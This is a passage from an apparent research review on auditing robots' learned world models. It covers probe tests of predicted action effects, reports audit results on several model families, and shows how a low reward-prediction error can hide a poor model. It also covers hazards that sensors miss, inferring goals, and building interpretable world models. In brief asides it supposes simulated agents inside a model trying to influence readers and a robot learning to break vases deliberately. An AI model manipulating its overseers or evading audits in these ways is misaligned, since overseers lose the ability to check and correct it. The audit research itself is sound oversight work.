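Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the cleaning robot's model correctly predicts what happens to the vase. Before looking at any model, the auditor writes down the question (is the vase intact?), the horizon (the end of the job), the actions to compare (fast and slow work) and the starting situations. The auditor also chooses the type of probe and the passing scores. An auditor who chose these afterwards could keep adjusting them until the model looked good or bad.

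Next, the auditor trains a probe on latent states computed from real camera images and tests it in rooms that weren't in its training data. If the probe can't detect whether the vase is currently intact, the audit stops.

If it can, the robot does the job both ways from the same starting point, and the auditor checks whether the probe detects the difference between the real outcomes. A probe that reads the current state well can still fail here, because an action's effect is often much smaller than the differences between situations. Suppose a robot's speed varies with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, its actions change that speed by only about 0.2 metres per second, and a probe reads the speed with a typical error of 0.5, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.75. If the probe's errors are independent, the difference between two readings has a typical error of about 0.7, and the $R^2$ for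 the effect is −11.5.

The auditor then runs the model forward under both actions and applies the same probe to the imagined outcomes. They compare the model's error with the error from guessing that the action has no effect, and with the probe's error on the real outcomes. Without this last comparison, the auditor would attribute the probe's own mistakes to the model.

The audit stops at the first test if the model doesn't distinguish intact vases from broken ones. A model that distinguishes them but mispredicts breakage fails the final comparison. When an audit stops early, Vakalis treats the model's predictions as uncertified rather than as passing or failing. The procedure gave the required verdict on ten synthetic systems built to test it, including one that had the right information but false dynamics and one that lacked that information.

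### What the audit found

The main test was the one on the simulated cheetah's speed, described earlier. It covered 96 groups of situations, each with three starting points and six comparisons between actions. A further test used a simulated finger that spins an object on a hinge. These are the $R^2$ scores:

| Task and models | Current state | Real effect | Imagined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, three LeWM models | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.3 to −3.4 |
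| Cheetah, five PreJEPA models | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Finger, three LeWM models | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

If an imagined effect is unrelated to the real one and $g$ times as large, its $R^2$ is $-g^2$. The cheetah models exaggerated effects by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6, which would give scores between about −2.9 and −6.8 and explain their extreme results. The PreJEPA models, which predict changes in the output of a fixed image encoder, instead predicted almost no effect.

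The three models trained on the finger task differed only in their random seeds. Two predicted part of the effect, but the third did worse than a guess of no effect. A good audit result for one training run is therefore weak evidence about the next. In all 11 runs, the imagined outcomes were less accurate than the probe's readings of the real outcomes.

None of these models learned from reward. Vakalis tried to audit three TD-MPC2 models, which do learn from reward, but every main test stopped early. In situations from the agent's ordinary behaviour, the probe could read the current speed but not the effects of actions. In situations reached by random actions, it couldn't read the speed reliably. An exploratory comparison of released TD-MPC2 models did produce scores. The largest model represented the current state accurately but predicted the effects of actions extremely badly, while a smaller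 one predicted them better than assuming nothing would change. This is too little evidence to say how often reward training causes the fault.

The data used for training may matter as much as the loss. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, kept the rest of a released TD-MPC2 system fixed and retrained only the part that predicts the next latent state. They then changed an action slightly and measured

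$$\text{AP} = \frac{\lVert \hat\Delta - \Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

where $\Delta$ is the real change in the outcome and $\hat\Delta$ the predicted change. Training on expert demonstrations gave accurate predictions of the state, but the model was much less reliable about altered actions. Adding random noise to the expert's actions left the error in the state about the same and made the predicted effects about 16 per cent more accurate for pushing a cube and 48 per cent for inserting a peg.

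A model trained with this kind of noise learns about small departures from normal behaviour, but not about what would happen if the hospital robot drove through intensive care at full speed. Auditing such actions also requires a simulator, because the auditor has to try different actions from exactly the same starting point. To include a frightened patient, someone would first have to build a simulator that models fear accurately.

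Auditors also can't rely on a model's own uncertainty. Among the five PreJEPA models, disagreement between predictions was a useful guide to error during ordinary behaviour (rank correlation 0.68) but not under random actions (0.03).

### Low reward error can hide a bad model

Developers of a reward-trained agent can easily monitor how well its model predicts reward. Vakalis compared reward predictions with predictions of a set of physical quantities in five released sizes of TD-MPC2 on the cheetah task. All five had reward errors between 0.03 and 0.09, but those with larger errors in the physical quantities earned less reward (rank correlation −0.90). The largest model, with 317 million weights, had nearly the best reward predictions but the worst physical ones, and it performed very badly at the task.

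These physical errors were probably relevant to the agents' goals, since the agents that made them also earned lower returns. That makes the result more worrying for an auditor, because if reward error doesn't reveal mistakes that accompany low returns, it is even less likely to reveal mistakes that don't lower returns. But the five models were all trained the same way on one task, so the correlation may not hold elsewhere, and it does not show that the physical errors caused the low returns.

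Vakalis also compared TD-MPC2 with three LeWM models trained on the same task without reward. The reward-trained model's error in the physical quantities was 0.84, against an average of 0.38 for LeWM. The gap remained when Vakalis used a nonlinear probe or kept only the seven quantities that the probes could read well in both kinds of model. But the two kinds of model took different inputs, and the comparison included only one training run of each reward-trained version, so it can't show that reward caused the gap.

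These LeWM models came from the same family as the ones that failed so badly in the cheetah audit, but the two measurements test different things. A model can predict roughly where a running cheetah will be by assuming that it keeps running, and still be wrong about what difference an action makes, which is what an auditor needs to know to judge whether the robot should work slowly.

### Predicting the agent and predicting the world

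To predict what an agent will do, an auditor should use the model the agent plans with, including its mistakes. But if that model is wrong, the auditor needs an accurate one from another source to predict what will happen as a result of the agent's actions.

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner pays 1 point for a clean floor and 10 for an intact vase, but the robot still plans with a model in which vases never break:

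| | Fast work | Slow work |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the robot's model | 10.9 | 10.8 |
| True value | 5.9 | 10.7 |

An auditor who reads the robot's model will correctly predict that it works fast. If the auditor then takes the forecast for the vase from the same model, they will expect no breakages in 1,000 jobs, when there will be about 500. An auditor who uses the true probabilities for everything will expect the robot to work slowly and break about 10. The right forecast takes the action from the robot's model and the outcome from the true one:

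$$a^* = \arg\max_a \tilde Q(s,a), \qquad s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, a^*)$$

Here $\tilde Q$ is the value in the robot's model and $p$ gives the real probabilities.

The false model also helps in choosing a remedy. Raising the reward for the vase to 100 points would not help, because the robot's model would still assign fast work a value 0.1 points higher than slow work. A bonus of 0.2 points for working slowly would change the robot's choice. Both predictions assume that the model stays fixed. If training continued with the larger vase reward, broken vases would cause large errors in predicted value, and the model would probably improve.

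There is some evidence that this kind of reading works in a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids described in text. Their probes recovered a rough map from the model's latent states, including the positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map, so a move that looks like a mistake on the real grid can make sense on the agent's map.

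An auditor still has to check that the agent uses the model. MuZero's policy prior, for example, can keep its search away from actions that its model overvalues. An auditor who examined only the model would wrongly expect the agent to take those actions.

### Missing hazards

If an auditor probes a robot's model for the concept of a broken vase and finds nothing, the model may still have the concept. The probe may be too simple or may examine the wrong part of the network.

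A behavioural test can sometimes show that a network carries a piece of information. If an auditor edits the robot's camera image to show a broken vase, changes nothing else, and the robot acts differently, some part of its network must register the edit. An unchanged action proves little, because the robot may detect the broken vase but have no goal that calls for a different action.

If the robot really has no concept of breakage, it can't plan to break vases as such, but that rules out little else. It also can't plan to avoid breaking them, so it will go on breaking half of them when it works fast. It could even learn to knock vases over on purpose, if its model represents them only as obstacles that slow down cleaning.

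In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between information sufficient for a task and information sufficient for safety. Two histories may lead to the same reward but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. They warn that MuZero-style models may omit such facts.

### Hazards that sensors do not show

A model may miss a hazard because of its sensors as well as its reward. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, found that models trained on observations can miss a hazard if the sensors don't show it. Their experiments used a real robot arm with a safety filter, a controller that predicts trouble and overrides the robot's planned action.

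In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. An ordinary camera shows the wax melting but not its temperature. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, because the observations don't show whether the situation is already unsafe. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it also had a thermal camera, but failed in 85 per cent of trials with only the ordinary one.

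The second task was to pour from an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill once it happens but not whether one is coming. The researchers call this a prediction gap. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20 per cent for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also received touch-sensor data made this mistake only once.

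To detect an estimation gap, the researchers measured how much of the uncertainty about safety an observation removes:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the safety label, $X$ the observation and $H$ the entropy. They estimated this share with a probe. The ordinary camera scored 0.22 for the wax and the thermal camera 0.80. Simple accuracy hid most of the gap, at 87 and 97 per cent, because a probe can be right most of the time when most situations are safe. For the rice, the camera scored 0.96, although its forecasts were poor. An auditor who only tested whether the model recognised spills would have missed the problem.

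Each gap had a partial remedy. For the wax, the researchers trained a model to reconstruct both ordinary and thermal images from ordinary images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but often earlier than necessary because it still had no thermal input. Like adding a prediction head for a chosen concept, this remedy requires someone to know about the hazard and measure it during training.

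For the rice, the researchers lowered the predicted risk at which the filter stops a pour, aiming to let through about 12 per cent of spills. The camera-only version and the version with touch then both let through 14 per cent. But when the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the camera-only version allowed 18 per cent of pours, while the version with touch allowed 60 per cent. The adjustment made the robot safer largely by making it refuse more often.

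Kim and colleagues ran these experiments in settings where they could control what was visible. A robot trained on reward would face both problems, because its sensors could miss the hazard and its training could lead it to discard whatever they did detect.

### What a model's distinctions reveal about its goal

An auditor might hope to infer what an agent wants from what its model keeps. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) gives an everyday example. Someone crossing a busy road needs to know where the crossing is and whether the signal is green, while someone hailing a taxi needs to know which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. If a model represented free taxis but not pedestrian signals, we could reasonably guess which task had shaped it.

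The inference is stronger when a distinction is missing. If a model predicts reward exactly from its latent state $\phi(s)$, then for any action $a$,

$$\phi(s) = \phi(s') \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s,a) = r(s',a)$$

If a robot's model predicts its reward exactly but doesn't distinguish intact vases from broken ones, the reward can't depend directly on whether a vase is broken. But a failed probe doesn't show that the model represents the two as the same.

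A distinction the model keeps is much weaker evidence about the agent's goals. A robot may register broken vases because it earns points for intact ones, because it earns points for broken ones, or because shards jam its brushes. It may also have learned the distinction from text before it received any reward. In each case, an auditor could find the same direction in the latent state.

Watching the robot in several environments would narrow this down. Suppose a vase stands near the edge of a table and the robot can push it either way for a small reward penalty. A robot rewarded for intact vases would push it back, and one rewarded for broken vases would push it off. A robot rewarded only for protecting its brushes would also push it back, but would leave it alone in a building where someone else clears up the shards. As Richens and colleagues note, earlier work on inferring rewards found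 that fully determining an agent's reward requires its optimal policies in multiple environments.

False beliefs also make it harder to infer an agent's goal from its behavior. The robot with 10 points at stake ignores the vase because its model wrongly treats vases as unbreakable. An observer who assumed the model was accurate would conclude that an intact vase was worth less than about 0.2 points to the robot, because a robot with an accurate model would work slowly to protect a vase worth more than that. The observer has to know the robot's model to infer its goal, but the distinctions in that model are a poor guide to the goal.

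Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derived bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its past behaviour, assuming that a world model guides it. According to Arghal and colleagues, such work also shows that gaps between the agent's model and the real environment limit what outsiders can infer about its goals. In one set of grids, they left their own agent a key that opened nothing. The agent picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Someone who saw only those moves might conclude that collecting keys was one of the agent's goals, though the key had no value in the task.

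### Building and interpreting the model first

Engineers could build the world model separately, train it to predict, and interpret it before any agent uses it, rather than audit whatever model an agent learns. In *Research Agenda* (September 2025), independent researcher Thane Ruthenis proposes an ambitious version of this, a powerful world model written in symbols that people can read, with no agent attached. He wants to use it as a source of knowledge, for example about how to make AI safe. Other researchers have suggested building a new agent on an interpreted model, whose designers could then state the agent's goals using concepts they had already found in the model.

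Ruthenis's method relies on compression. The shortest description of a large and varied dataset would state each regularity once and reuse it, so he expects its parts to match the natural abstractions discussed earlier. If engineers measure the description's length in a language such as Python, it has to define any unfamiliar concept using simpler ones, and the shortest definitions should form a chain of small steps that a person can follow. He compares the remaining work to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

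One of several objections in the replies was that the world contains endless facts to learn. Someone who cared about wrinkled shirts could study them for ever, so a good model may need an agent whose interests decide what is worth learning. Ruthenis answered that engineers can choose the data, and that a model only needs basic concepts that people can combine when they need them. This seems reasonable for a limited subject such as a hospital ward. But the engineers' interests would then decide what the model learns, as reward did before, so a hazard they overlook could still be missing.

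Another critic argued that much of the world can be predicted only by modeling the agents in it. A powerful model would have to simulate people and perhaps other AI systems, and these simulated agents might try to influence whoever reads the results. Ruthenis considers this a serious danger and suggests training on physics or biology data that contain no agents. Such data might suit his purpose but would help little in auditing the hospital robot, because fear, consent and dignity all concern people.

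Another risk is that someone will take the finished model and train an agent on it with reinforcement learning. Ruthenis would share the most sensitive methods only with trusted people. His critic pointed out that the AI industry has a poor record of such restraint.

The most immediate difficulty is that nobody knows how to build it. One researcher in program induction, which tries to infer programs from data, thought that building it would require a major revolution in that field. Ruthenis replied that he would use different tools, but he said he had only preliminary ideas for one of the three main subproblems, which was how to divide raw data into examples from which a program could learn abstractions.

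In a more modest version that needs no breakthrough, engineers could train an ordinary predictive model on recordings from the hospital, add prediction heads for the hazards they know about, and use it to forecast the effects of the robot's planned actions. The robot could keep its own reward-shaped model, which auditors would read only to predict its choices. Wang and colleagues caution that a model used to evaluate another system is useful only if it is sufficiently independent of that system and covers the conditions in which the system will work. A predictive model trained only on the robot's routine deliveries might be no better than the robot's own model at predicting the effects of a blocked door during a fire.

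Training such a model for prediction wouldn't by itself make it trustworthy. The LeWM models that failed the cheetah audit learned by prediction alone. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) describes a related fault in agents that score a description of the world by how well it predicts its own labels. A coarse description that merges two states needing different actions can score higher than the true one, and the labels the agent generates by acting on it can't show that it is wrong. So the separate model would have to pass the same audit as the robot's own model.

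If engineers then built an agent on the separate model, they would have to decide whether to let reward training change its weights. If they froze the weights, the audit would still describe the model, but the agent could learn to rely on other parts of its network instead. Otherwise, the audit would describe only the model before reward training, and the auditors would have to repeat it afterward.
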